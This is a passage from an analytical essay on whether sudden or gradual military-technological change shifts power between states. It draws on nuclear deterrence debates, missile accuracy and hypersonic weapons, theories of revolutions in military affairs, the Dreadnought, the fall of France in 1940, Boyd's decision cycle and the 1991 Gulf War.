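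The military and imperial effects took decades or centuries to appear, as gradualists would predict, but some then came suddenly. Prussia had developed its network and staff slowly, but the resulting advantage helped it defeat Austria in seven weeks and the main armies of France in about two months. This fits the threshold thesis better than either of its rivals. France then copied the Prussian system, and by 1914 it could mobilise about as quickly as Germany. Prussia's lead in speed had lasted only a few years, but the German Empire it helped to create still existed in 1914.

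## Nuclear weapons and missiles: a jump in force, a jump in speed and slow gains in accuracy

Railways and telegraphs mostly took decades to change relations between states. Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate for a faster effect, since they produced the largest jump in AI Impacts' data. They also allow an unusually close comparison of sudden and gradual change, because the same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, went through both. Explosive force jumped in 1945, and the speed of intercontinental delivery jumped in 1957. Accuracy and sensing then improved gradually over the following decades. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each change built on the ones before it.

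### 1945: the bomb and mutual vulnerability

According to the *nuclear revolution* thesis, nuclear weapons transformed politics between the great powers by making war between them unwinnable. Its best-known defender, the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues roughly as follows in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988).

1. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than any earlier war, and the societies that fought it might never recover.
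2. Both sides would suffer this destruction, so neither could win even in a modest sense. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if they had let the Nazis succeed. Nobody could say the same after a nuclear war.
3. The destruction could come within days or hours. A government could not count on fighting for a while and then negotiating if the costs grew too high.
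4. Any serious clash might escalate to all-out war, even if neither side wanted that.
5. Leaders will therefore avoid such clashes unless the stakes are extremely high, and a local military advantage won't help a state much where its opponent's interests are deeply involved.

If this is right, having more nuclear weapons than a rival also stops mattering much. As d'Ambruoso explains in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (2021), a larger conventional force used to give a state more bargaining power, but revolution theorists think a small nuclear force works practically as well as a large one.

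Powell's bargaining model also suggests that a jump in destructive force may have made later jumps in power less dangerous. In the model, the more a war would destroy, the larger a coming shift in power has to be to provoke one. If war would destroy half of what the two sides are fighting over, the rival's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points. That is impossible, so no shift, however sudden, could make a preventive war worthwhile.

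John Mueller objected that nuclear weapons were "essentially irrelevant" to the long peace, because another world war would have been terrible enough without them. He compared nuclear war and conventional world war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and the fifth. The first is more frightening, but hardly anyone would choose either. Jervis replied that most people in Germany and Japan survived the war and many prospered afterwards, while the Allies could reasonably think that fighting had been worth it. Conventional wars can also be quick, with light losses for the winner, as Germany's were in 1939–40 and Israel's was in 1967. Without nuclear weapons, he thought, each side would have kept looking for a way to win like that.

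Jervis makes the stronger argument in this exchange, though he agreed with Mueller that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with what it had. A satisfied power might have kept the peace without nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from forty years without a great-power war how much the bomb contributed.

His argument also depends on both sides being vulnerable, which they weren't in 1945. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years, yet it didn't try to drive the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. This is a problem for the jump thesis, because the largest jump on record gained the United States surprisingly little. Mutual vulnerability came much later. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, quotes Henry Kissinger's estimate that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons against about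 2,000 American ones. Leitenberg thinks the United States kept a large ability to destroy Soviet nuclear forces until the mid-1970s.

Soviet nuclear weapons, however, had a political effect before the Soviet Union had as many as the United States. Kennedy was already very cautious in 1962, when the Soviet Union could have hit only a few dozen targets in America. This suggests that deterrence has a threshold that a fairly small force can meet, and the Soviet Union reached it through years of building.

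Critics of the thesis point out that the superpowers kept competing as though superiority mattered. Leitenberg says that American nuclear war plans were aimed essentially at Soviet forces from the early 1950s, and that Soviet doctrine called for striking first until at least the late 1960s. Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* accepts the core logic but doubts that the political effects were as far-reaching as Jervis expected. Avey's *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books that attack the thesis and finds that they reinforce one part of it, the fear that a war might escalate by accident. The bomb seems to have given great powers a strong reason not to fight each other, but it didn't stop them from competing in other ways.

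### 1957: from hours to minutes

The first intercontinental missile suddenly cut flight times from hours to minutes, but *warning time*, the interval between detecting an attack and being hit, fell and then partly recovered. In the late 1950s, radars across the Arctic could have given North America a few hours' notice of a bomber attack. Missile-warning radars, which began operating in Greenland around 1960, gave only about fifteen minutes. From the 1970s, satellites could detect the flame of a rocket at launch, which raised the warning of an attack from Soviet territory to almost half an hour, nearly the whole flight. Virilio's account, in which warning time only ever shrinks, leaves out this recovery.

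The Soviet R-7 missile of 1957 was also much less useful than its speed suggests. It took most of a day to prepare for launch, and the Soviet Union never had more than about ten ready for use. Missiles that a crew could fire within minutes became common only in the 1960s. This fits Korzekwa's observation that the first version of a new technology usually has little practical value.

Once such missiles were common, a state that waited to be hit might lose its bombers and missiles on the ground. One answer was *launch on warning*, or firing before the attacker's warheads arrive. This saves the missiles but leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack, and recognized the mistake within minutes.

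Virilio was partly right that short warning times would take the decision to fire away from national leaders. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult him. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that would have allowed a few officers in a bunker to order a launch if they lost contact with the leadership. But both arrangements were for emergencies, and in normal conditions the two governments left the decision to their national leaders.

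Submarines removed much of the need for a quick decision. An enemy can't destroy a submarine it can't find, so a government can hold back the missiles on board until the facts are clear. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce*, the US Navy argued in 1959 that the ability to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough, and that 45 submarines carrying its new Polaris missile would provide nearly all the force required. Other officials judged this too risky, and the United States kept its bombers and land-based missiles.

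Diplomacy adapted more slowly. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow typically took about six hours to deliver, several times longer than a missile's flight. The two governments opened a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", in August 1963. Teleprinters had existed for decades, so the earlier delay was mainly organisational.

Arms control treaties also covered missiles, but flight time was seldom their main subject. The SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 concentrated on numbers. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which lasted until 2019, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These included American missiles in West Germany that could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes.

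Some people wanted to abolish all ballistic missiles. According to *The Case for the US ICBM Force* (2018), they argued that fast missiles that cannot be recalled leave too little time for decisions in a crisis. Their plan would have kept nuclear warheads on slower aircraft, so they evidently considered speed itself dangerous.

Missile speed and nuclear force have each existed without the other. In 1944 and 1945 Germany fired some 3,000 V-2 missiles, mainly at London and Antwerp. They arrived in about five minutes and nothing could stop them, but each carried only about a ton of explosive, and they did not change the outcome of the war. Between 1945 and 1957, only aircraft could carry nuclear weapons between continents, and they were slow but terrifying. Jervis's argument depends on destruction within days or hours, which bombers could already achieve. The warheads therefore explain most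 of the reluctance to fight, while missile speed explains the alert forces and the fear of a mistaken launch.

Missiles did help make the United States vulnerable, since few Soviet bombers could have got through its air defences. The missiles' range mattered more than their speed, but a ballistic missile has to be fast to travel that far, so the gains in range and speed arrived together.

### How slow gains in accuracy add up

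Accuracy hardly matters in an attack on a city, but an attack on missile silos depends on it. According to Scientific American (1983), an American silo could withstand a blast pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch, so a half-megaton warhead had to explode within roughly 300 metres to destroy it.

Let *R* be that lethal distance and *C* the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. The standard estimate of the chance that one warhead destroys the silo, if the missile works, is

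1 − (1/2)^((*R*/*C*)²).

With *R* at 300 metres, the estimate gives the following results.

| Half of warheads land within | Chance that one destroys the silo |
|---|---|
| 1,200 metres | 4% |
| 600 metres | 16% |
| 300 metres | 50% |
| 150 metres | 94% |

Each row halves the error, but the second and third halvings matter far more than the first. If engineers improved guidance at a constant rate for thirty years, silos could go from safe to hopelessly vulnerable in the last ten, which is roughly what the threshold thesis predicts. Increasing the warhead's yield is less effective because the lethal distance grows only with the cube root of yield, so halving the error is worth as much as an eightfold increase in yield.

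The defender can improve too. In Leitenberg's example, a missile threatens a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but the threat probably disappears if the owner strengthens the silo to 2,000. The threat can also return, as it did in the 1970s when both superpowers fitted each missile with several independently aimed warheads, so one missile could attack several silos. Some Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which the Soviet Union could destroy most US land-based missiles and then deter retaliation by threatening American cities. In 1983 a presidential commission concluded that the vulnerability of one part of the force didn't much matter as long as other parts could survive.

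Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that such reassurance is becoming harder to give. *Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons, as opposed to its cities. Their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, says that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. On the formula above, the ratio of lethal distance to error rose about fivefold, or some 5 per cent a year. (The formula ignores missiles that fail, and bigger warheads may account for part of the gain.)

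Suppose an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos. If the two succeed or fail independently, about 166 silos survive at the 1985 odds and only two at the 2017 odds. The actual result in 1985 would probably have been worse for the attacker, since a first warhead that missed could destroy or deflect the second. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that, in Lieber and Press's analysis, accurate warheads no longer miss, so the attacker can safely send a second in case the first breaks down. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to avoid heavy fallout, so an attack could kill fewer civilians, which may make it more tempting in a crisis.

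States protect weapons by hiding them as well as by putting them in silos. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing, including AI, have since made hiding much harder. They add that, at times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

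### Whether deterrence is eroding

The evidence on hiding is much thinner than the evidence on silos. Ludvik points out that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about submarines, which shows how vulnerable submarines were then but doesn't establish how vulnerable they are now. Lieber and Press's study of mobile missiles covers North Korea's road network, and they admit in a footnote that the results don't apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

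In a published reply, *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) object that better computers can't overcome every limit set by physics. An enemy has to be able to hear an American missile submarine before it can follow it by sound. Lieber and Press don't estimate the greatest distance at which the submarine can be heard, which is the crucial number.

The United States also looks safe from a disarming strike by Russia. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* modelled four Russian attacks on American silos and assumed that every Russian missile would work perfectly. Between about 102 and 205 American missiles survived, along with roughly 1,000 warheads on submarines. With that many weapons left, the United States could retaliate without launching on warning.

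*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the view of other defenders of deterrence, who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters because an attacker has to worry about the weapons it might miss. The historical record so far supports them. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear states in several crises but never carried one out. He attributes this partly to conventional forces, alliances and norms, so the record may not be a good guide if small arsenals become still easier to destroy.

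Lieber and Press accept that nuclear arsenals can still be protected. They argue only that protection is becoming harder, which widens the gap between rich nuclear powers and poor ones. This change in power relations came from decades of small improvements, but the slow pace also gave rivals time to build mobile missiles, submarines and larger arsenals. China may be an example. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected it to roughly double its deployed arsenal within a few years, from about 350 warheads to 700. A state that feared a disarming strike would do this, though China may have other reasons too.

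### Hypersonic weapons: speed again

If missile speed mattered less than warheads in 1957, a further gain in speed should matter even less. This can be tested with hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Supporters often say they will revolutionise warfare. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft* says they shorten the time for decisions and could leave leaders unable to rely on warning.

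Long-range ballistic missiles already fly several times faster than the hypersonic threshold, so it is useful to compare hypersonic weapons with them. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a *boost-glide* weapon, which a rocket accelerates to high speed before it glides unpowered to its target. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an American experimental vehicle, and compared it with a ballistic missile carrying the same weight on the same rocket.

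The glider takes a lower and therefore shorter path than an ordinary ballistic missile, which climbs more than 1,000 kilometres above the earth. But the glider needs air to stay up, and the air slows it down. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 kilometres. Over intercontinental distances, it arrives slightly sooner than a ballistic missile on the usual high path, but later than one on a *depressed trajectory*, a flatter path that the same rocket could fly.

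Tracy and Wright conclude that hypersonic weapons are an evolutionary development and that claims of shorter delivery times are false. The conclusion about delivery times is slightly too strong, because their own results show a modest gain over the usual path. That gain is a few minutes at most, far less than the hours that the first intercontinental missile saved.

They also found that the weapons are easy to see from space. Satellites would detect the launch, and older American warning satellites could see the glider's heat for the first 19 minutes of its glide, by which time it would have covered about three-quarters of its maximum range. Newer satellites could follow it almost the whole way. After they lost it, it could turn aside by at most about 200 kilometres.

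Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, is a good model for newer weapons. Tracy and Wright accept that better designs could change their results significantly. A glider with less drag would keep more of its speed, but it would need a similar rocket, so satellites would still detect the launch.

A better argument for hypersonic weapons is that they can manoeuvre. A glider can approach from an unexpected direction and fly beneath defences designed to hit warheads in space. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, reply that a glider must stay fast to evade the best defences within the atmosphere, and that turning slows it down. Combat has not settled whether gliders can evade those defences. In 2023 Ukraine used an American Patriot system to shoot down a Russian Kinzhal, which Russia calls hypersonic, but the Kinzhal is an air-launched ballistic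 missile, so shooting it down is weak evidence about gliders.

Wright and Tracy extended their work to engine-powered weapons in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, published online in January 2025. That May, the American government announced Golden Dome, a missile shield meant to stop both hypersonic and ballistic weapons. As of 2026, no state had used an intercontinental glider in war, so both sides of the debate still relied on models and tests.

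How much a glider reduces warning depends heavily on which country is attacked. Ground radar can't detect a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres, because of the earth's curvature. At 3 kilometres a second, a glider covers the last 400 kilometres in a little over two minutes. The United States and Russia have satellites that give much earlier warning, and China was reportedly building its own system with Russian help when Tracy and Wright published their study. For a country that relies on radar alone, even a glider slower than a ballistic missile could reduce warning from many minutes to about two.

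## Revolutions in military affairs and the role of tempo

Hypersonic gliders are the latest weapons whose supporters promise a revolution in warfare. Defence analysts have a theory of *revolutions in military affairs* (RMAs), which are large gains in military effectiveness that come from combining new technology with new systems, operating concepts and organisation. Andrew Krepinevich, the theory's best-known author, describes a change that may take decades to build up and that soldiers then recognise quite suddenly. Many readers nonetheless take the theory to be the jump thesis applied to war.

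### From Swedish musketeers to the Pentagon

The idea of a revolution in military affairs began with the historian Michael Roberts, who argued in a 1955 lecture in Belfast that Europe had gone through a military revolution between 1560 and 1660. *The New Military Revolution* (Echevarria and Shaw, 1992) summarizes his reasoning. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden combined drilled lines of musketeers with lighter field guns, which helped him win battles outright. Commanders could then attempt bolder strategies over larger areas. Those strategies needed bigger standing armies, and states had to create new institutions to pay and supply them.

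*The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers, 1993) recounts how Geoffrey Parker revised this thesis. In 1976 Parker accepted the basic idea but complained that Roberts had given Gustavus too much credit and paid too little attention to sieges. In a 1988 book he used the thesis to explain Europe's conquests before 1800, the puzzle that Hoffman later took up.

Soviet officers became interested in military revolutions for a more practical reason. In the 1970s the United States began developing sensors and missiles that could find and hit Soviet tanks far behind the front. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov and his colleagues concluded that quality was becoming far more important than numbers. They called a network of sensors, computers and long-range weapons a *reconnaissance-strike complex*, and the whole change a *military-technical revolution*. Metz and Kievit (1995) remark in *Strategy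 and the Revolution in Military Affairs* that these officers, as Marxists, were comfortable with the idea that revolutions drive history.

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, had noticed these writings in the late 1970s. He recalls in his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that the Americans were building the new weapons while the Soviets were working out what those weapons meant. In 1991 he asked Krepinevich, then his military assistant, to find out whether the Soviets were right. Krepinevich concluded that they were, and that the change had only begun. His assessment circulated in July 1992 and appeared in print ten years later. The term "military-technical revolution" later became "revolution in military affairs", because some readers had taken "technical" to mean that only technology counted.

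### Four elements and ten revolutions

Krepinevich gave the theory its standard form in his 1994 National Interest essay, *Cavalry to Computer*. By his definition, a military revolution occurs when armed forces apply new technologies to "a significant number of military systems" and combine them with "innovative operational concepts and organizational adaptation" in a way that "fundamentally alters the character ...". Military effectiveness has to rise dramatically, "often an order of magnitude or greater".

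The four elements are technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. Krepinevich thinks each is necessary and none is enough by itself. A better engine is a technological change, and a tank with that engine and a radio is a system. An army still needs a plan for using its tanks, such as breaking through at one point and driving deep into the enemy's rear. It also needs units that can carry out the plan, such as the German panzer division.

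He counts as many as ten revolutions since the fourteenth century.

| Revolution | Period | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 14th century | Archers and pikemen defeat armoured cavalry |
| Artillery | 15th century | Cannon bring down castle walls |
| Sail and shot | 1490s to 1650 | Sailing ships with heavy guns replace galleys |
| Fortress | 16th century | Low, thick walls withstand cannon |
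| Gunpowder | 1550s to 1630s | Musketeers fire in drilled lines |
| Napoleonic | Around 1800 | Mass armies fight in self-sufficient divisions |
| Land warfare | From the mid-19th century | Railways, telegraphs and rifled guns |
| Naval | 1840s to 1906 | Steel ships with turbines and long-range guns |
| Interwar | 1918 to 1939 | Tanks, aircraft, radio and radar |
| Nuclear | From 1945 | Nuclear warheads, later on missiles |

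Krepinevich's dates make it clear that he doesn't think military revolutions have to be quick. He says the naval revolution took roughly half a century, while nuclear weapons, missiles and the doctrine and organisation to go with them took about fifteen years. The pace depends partly on how intensely the great powers are competing. Krepinevich's history is not always reliable. For example, he says the Venetians won an overwhelming victory at Preveza in 1538, but the Ottomans won that battle.

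He gives no way to measure the gain in effectiveness, and a tenfold gain need not be sudden. The rise in French infantry fire that Hoffman estimated would be large enough to qualify, but it took 150 years.

### Murray's and Rogers's versions

Murray's *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West* divides the same centuries differently. It describes five *military-social revolutions*, which changed how states governed as well as how they fought. They are the rise of the modern state, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, the merging of the French and Industrial Revolutions from the American Civil War to the world wars, and the advance of science and information technology since 1945. Several RMAs took place within these larger changes. The rise of the modern state lasted from the fifteenth century to the end of the eighteenth, so a military-social revolution can be very gradual.

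Rogers proposes a model from biology, *punctuated equilibrium*, which Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould published in 1972. In this theory of evolution, a species changes little for a long time and then a great deal in a short burst. Rogers thinks each military revolution was an attempt to correct an imbalance that the last one had created. In the fifteenth century, cannon made castles easy to capture. Engineers responded with low, thick fortifications that cannon couldn't quickly destroy. According to Murray, attackers then needed armies of 40,000 or more to besiege a major fortress, and paying for them forced changes in government. Krepinevich's four elements describe what a revolution consists of, but Rogers also suggests why one revolution should lead to another.

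The disagreements extend to individual cases such as the English longbow, which Rogers and Krepinevich count among the causes of the first revolution. Rogers calculates that a six-foot bow at full draw stored about 50% more energy than the shorter Welsh bow, which may have been enough to make arrows lethal against armour. Murray denies that the longbow started a revolution, because archers had to train from childhood and other countries couldn't copy the system. He considers gunpowder artillery the first RMA. The first guns were poor weapons that sometimes exploded, but gun-makers could keep improving them, and by his test this long progress made gunpowder important.

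### Sudden recognition of a gradual change

Krepinevich raises an objection to his own theory, asking why a change that takes ten or twenty years shouldn't be called evolution. *Signs of a Revolution* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1995) makes the same objection. Marshall had just told the Senate that the new revolution might take twenty to fifty years, and the article objected that the word suggested "a suddenness that isn't there".

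Krepinevich replies that the change builds gradually but soldiers recognise it suddenly. He compares it to water, which cools gradually but turns to ice only at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. Technology and military innovation, he says, accumulate until, at some critical point, the old ideas about how to fight no longer work. Soldiers realise this within a fairly short period and must either adapt quickly or fall far behind. This threshold thesis differs from the claim that sudden inventions matter most.

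It also differs from his 1992 assessment, in which Krepinevich said that the magnitude of the change was what made it revolutionary. People don't always recognize a large change right away. Rifled muskets made Napoleonic attacks disastrous in the American Civil War, but by his own account generals on both sides took years to fully understand this. With nuclear weapons, nearly everyone saw at once that they were revolutionary.

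The comparison with water also makes the theory look easier to test than it is. Water's freezing point is known in advance, and a thermometer shows how close the water is to it. Krepinevich doesn't name a quantity that a general staff could watch, or a value at which its methods would fail. Without such a measure and threshold, no result can count against the theory. An analyst can explain a quick victory by saying that the winner recognised the revolution and the loser didn't, and a long stalemate by saying that neither side recognised it or that both adapted equally well.

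This problem is worse because his list contains only successes. In *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, Hundley (1999) thinks there have probably been as many failed RMAs as successful ones. His examples of failures include the nuclear-powered military aircraft and the electromagnetic gun. Without the failures, nobody can tell whether the four elements reliably lead to a revolution or whether historians look for them only after one has happened.

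Still, researchers can sometimes date recognition from evidence such as orders for new ships. According to Hundley, the US Navy began experimenting with aircraft in 1910 and took almost three decades to develop carrier warfare. Wirtz (2023), in *A Strategist’s Guide to Disruptive Innovation*, notes that after the Battle of Midway in June 1942 the Navy limited its battleship programme to ships already under construction and cancelled the next class. This fits the pattern Krepinevich describes, in which a quick change of orders follows decades of experiment. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to decide what counts as recognition before finding out who won.

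Hundley's own definition is easier to check. He says an RMA must make one of a dominant military's core competencies, or basic skills, obsolete or irrelevant, or create a new one. That test might exclude the change from wooden to steel ships, which Krepinevich counts as a revolution, at least for battles between surface fleets. Hundley points out that rival fleets formed parallel lines and fired at each other both in the Napoleonic Wars, before the change, and a century later in the First World War, after it. The number of revolutions therefore depends on the definition, and Metz and Kievit conclude that the subject still lacks a mature theory. They mention that the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler count only two in all of history.

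### HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906

The battleship *Dreadnought* is a good test of how long a sudden lead lasts. It carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and its turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than its predecessors. Britain built it in little over a year. Yet Krepinevich places it at the end of the naval revolution, after sixty years in which French and British engineers had introduced screw propellers, iron armour and better guns. The American and Japanese navies were already working on similar designs, so the type would soon have appeared without Britain.

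Britain had the new ship to itself only briefly. Germany laid down its own dreadnoughts in 1907, and Krepinevich writes in The National Interest that by 1910 it could partly offset the British advantage. He still thinks those four years mattered. They alarmed Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German naval build-up, and the German fleet would have been badly outclassed in a war during that period. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts, to fit the larger ships, and didn't finish until 1914.

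The Dreadnought may have done the most harm to the navy that introduced it, which Wirtz calls the "Dreadnought effect". If Britain had forty older battleships and Germany had twenty, a new type that made all sixty obsolete would erase Britain's lead of twenty ships, and both countries would start again from almost nothing. Britain still stayed ahead in the race that followed by spending more and building faster, as gradualists would expect.

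On Powell's argument, a temporary lead can also be a reason to fight. Metz and Kievit suggest that the danger is greatest just after a breakthrough, before rivals have found a response. John Fisher, the admiral behind the *Dreadnought*, suggested a surprise attack on the German fleet in harbour, but the British government never took up the idea. War came in 1914, after the technical gap had closed.

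### France, 1940

France had much less time to adapt. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Krepinevich judges that British and French armoured forces roughly equalled the German ones in size and quality, and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios. Hundley goes further, saying that the French had more and better tanks than the Germans.

The Germans did have some advantages in equipment. Their air force was stronger over the battlefield, and many French tanks lacked radios and had one-man turrets, so the commander had to aim and load the gun while deciding where to go. Even so, the collapse is difficult to explain by equipment. The French spread most of their tanks among the infantry as mobile fire support, while the Germans concentrated theirs in ten panzer divisions, equipped with radios and supported by motorised infantry and dive-bombers.

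The tanks, aircraft and radios used in May 1940 had been improving gradually for more than twenty years, and every army could follow their progress. Hundley says the Germans had been experimenting with tanks since the early 1920s. A sudden shift in power can therefore come from gradual technical progress if one side organises itself to use that progress and the other doesn't. The *Dreadnought* was nearly the reverse case, a sudden technical advance after which the balance between Britain and Germany changed rather little.

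### Boyd's decision cycle

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, thought that the Germans won because of their tempo. His thinking about tempo began with air combat in the Korean War. American pilots shot down many more Soviet-built MiG-15s than they lost F-86s, although the MiG could climb faster and fly higher. Boyd noticed that the F-86's better view and powered controls let its pilot see what was happening and change manoeuvre sooner. American pilots were also better trained than most of their opponents, which makes it harder to tell how much the aircraft mattered.

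In briefings from the 1970s onwards, Boyd described conflict as a repeated cycle of four steps. Each side *observes* the situation, *orients* itself by fitting what it sees to its experience and expectations, *decides* what to do, and *acts*. Orientation is the most important step, because someone with the wrong picture of the battle will misread good information. A side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the old one. The opponent's actions then suit circumstances that no longer exist, and after several rounds its commanders may stop understanding the battle at all.

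The effect of delay is simple to calculate. If an attacker advances at speed *v* and the defender takes time *T* to gather reports, decide and move troops, the defender's response aims at a position that is out of date by

*v* × *T*.

German tanks covered about 230 kilometres in the week between crossing the river Meuse at Sedan and reaching the Channel coast, or roughly 33 kilometres a day. A French response that took two days would have been about 65 kilometres behind the tanks, while one that took six hours would have been about 8 kilometres behind.

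The tanks' speed hardly limited this advance. A German medium tank could drive 33 kilometres on a good road in about an hour. The rest of the day was spent fighting, refuelling, making repairs and waiting for orders, so the Germans gained more from good communications and officers who acted without asking permission than they would have from a faster tank.

Events at Sedan fit Boyd's account well. On the evening of 13 May, French commanders prepared a counter-attack against the German infantry who had just crossed the Meuse, but their troops did not attack until the next morning. By then German engineers had built a bridge and tanks had crossed it. Meanwhile, the French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, was trying to direct the defence from a headquarters near Paris that had no radio.

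However, we can't tell from the campaign whether tempo was decisive by itself. The Germans attacked through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French had their weaker divisions, and Gamelin had sent his best mobile reserve towards the Netherlands. A slower attacker might also have broken through that deployment, and a fast one might have failed if the French had kept reserves behind Sedan. German commanders did not consistently favour speed either, and senior ones ordered several halts because they were nervous about the gap between the tanks and the infantry. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argues that *blitzkrieg* was largely improvised, which makes 1940 a less convincing example of an army discovering an operating concept in advance.

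The German army had a similar advantage in tempo when it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. It surrounded several Soviet armies within months but still lost the war. The Soviet Union had room to retreat and the factories and men to replace its losses, and within a few years it had learned to fight the same way. Tempo seems most valuable when the attacker can win before the defender can use its other strengths.

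### The Gulf War as a precursor

The Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, made RMAs a popular subject. After almost six weeks of bombing, the ground campaign took about a hundred hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that coalition aircraft hit 150 separate targets on the first day, whereas the US Eighth Air Force hit only about fifty sets of targets in all of 1943.

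That is roughly a thousandfold rise in the daily rate, though the comparison overstates the newer force's advantage if a "set" contained several targets. The two campaigns were 48 years apart, and steady growth of about 16 per cent a year would produce the same increase over that period. The figures alone therefore do not show whether the rise came from a revolution or from a long period of rapid improvement.

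Those who saw the 1991 Gulf War as a new kind of war stressed the speed and accuracy of the coalition's weapons. Echevarria and Shaw also give the case against this view. Many of the weapons were old, including B-52 bombers from the 1950s and M60 tanks from the 1960s, and the coalition's wide sweep around the Iraqi flank resembled Robert E. Lee's manoeuvre at Chancellorsville in 1863. Echevarria and Shaw nonetheless believed a revolution was under way, because old and new methods normally coexist for some time.

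Krepinevich did not think the Gulf War met his criteria. He saw no dramatic change in American doctrine and no major new organisations. American aircraft had dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on South-East Asia in 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf War. He called the 1991 war a "precursor war" and compared it to the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where the British first used large numbers of tanks and aircraft together. The British broke the German line within hours but had no plan for what to do next. If the comparison was right, he thought, armies in the early 1990s were about where they had been in the early 1920s, with the real revolution still ahead.

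Metz and Kievit also mention the possibility that the coalition won because it was better trained in methods from the 1930s and 1940s, which would place the Gulf War in the last stage of *blitzkrieg*. Experts could place the same war near the beginning of one revolution or at the end of another, which shows that the theory rules out little.

### Biddle and the battle of 73 Easting

Stephen Biddle offers the most developed alternative in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), where he asks why the coalition lost so few people. Of its 795,000 troops, 240 died, fewer than one in 3,000. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 Six-Day War and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland or France. The most accurate published forecast was three times too high, and most were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

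Biddle disputes the popular answer that bombing had already destroyed the Iraqi army. He says about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and he estimates that at least 600 of them were in units that fought back. The entire German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. John Mueller argues instead in *The Perfect Enemy* that the Iraqis were so weak that little can be learned from the war about anyone's methods. He thinks their army was far smaller than the American military claimed and that no more than a few thousand of its soldiers died. Biddle accepts that the conscripts near the border mostly surrendered, but says the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, did not.

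His main evidence is the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry troop of 9 tanks and 12 Bradley armoured vehicles ran into a Republican Guard position and destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. With two neighbouring troops, it wiped out a brigade. In the whole battle, the Americans lost one vehicle and one man to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had not given up, since they shot at the Americans from close range and counter-attacked after dark.

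Biddle attributes this result to a combination of American technology and Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis had piled loose sand in front of many of their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop modern tank shells, and the mounds helped the Americans spot the positions. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. American crews, whose thermal sights worked in the sandstorm, were therefore firing at exposed tanks with unprepared crews.

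To test this explanation, Biddle used a computer reconstruction of the battle that followed each vehicle minute by minute. Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, had reproduced the fighting with Janus, a combat simulation. Researchers could change one condition at a time and rerun the battle, for example by giving the Iraqis proper positions and warning, or by taking away the Americans' thermal sights. Biddle concludes that coalition casualties were so low because of both the Iraqi mistakes and the new weapons. Without the mistakes, casualties would probably have reached or exceeded prewar forecasts. With the mistakes but without the new weapons, the coalition would still have lost far more people than it did.

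If he is right, a new weapon's effect on the balance of power depends on the opponent's skill. A thermal sight may be devastating against an army that leaves its tanks exposed but only moderately useful against one that hides them. A technological jump would then shift power most when the opponent is unskilled.

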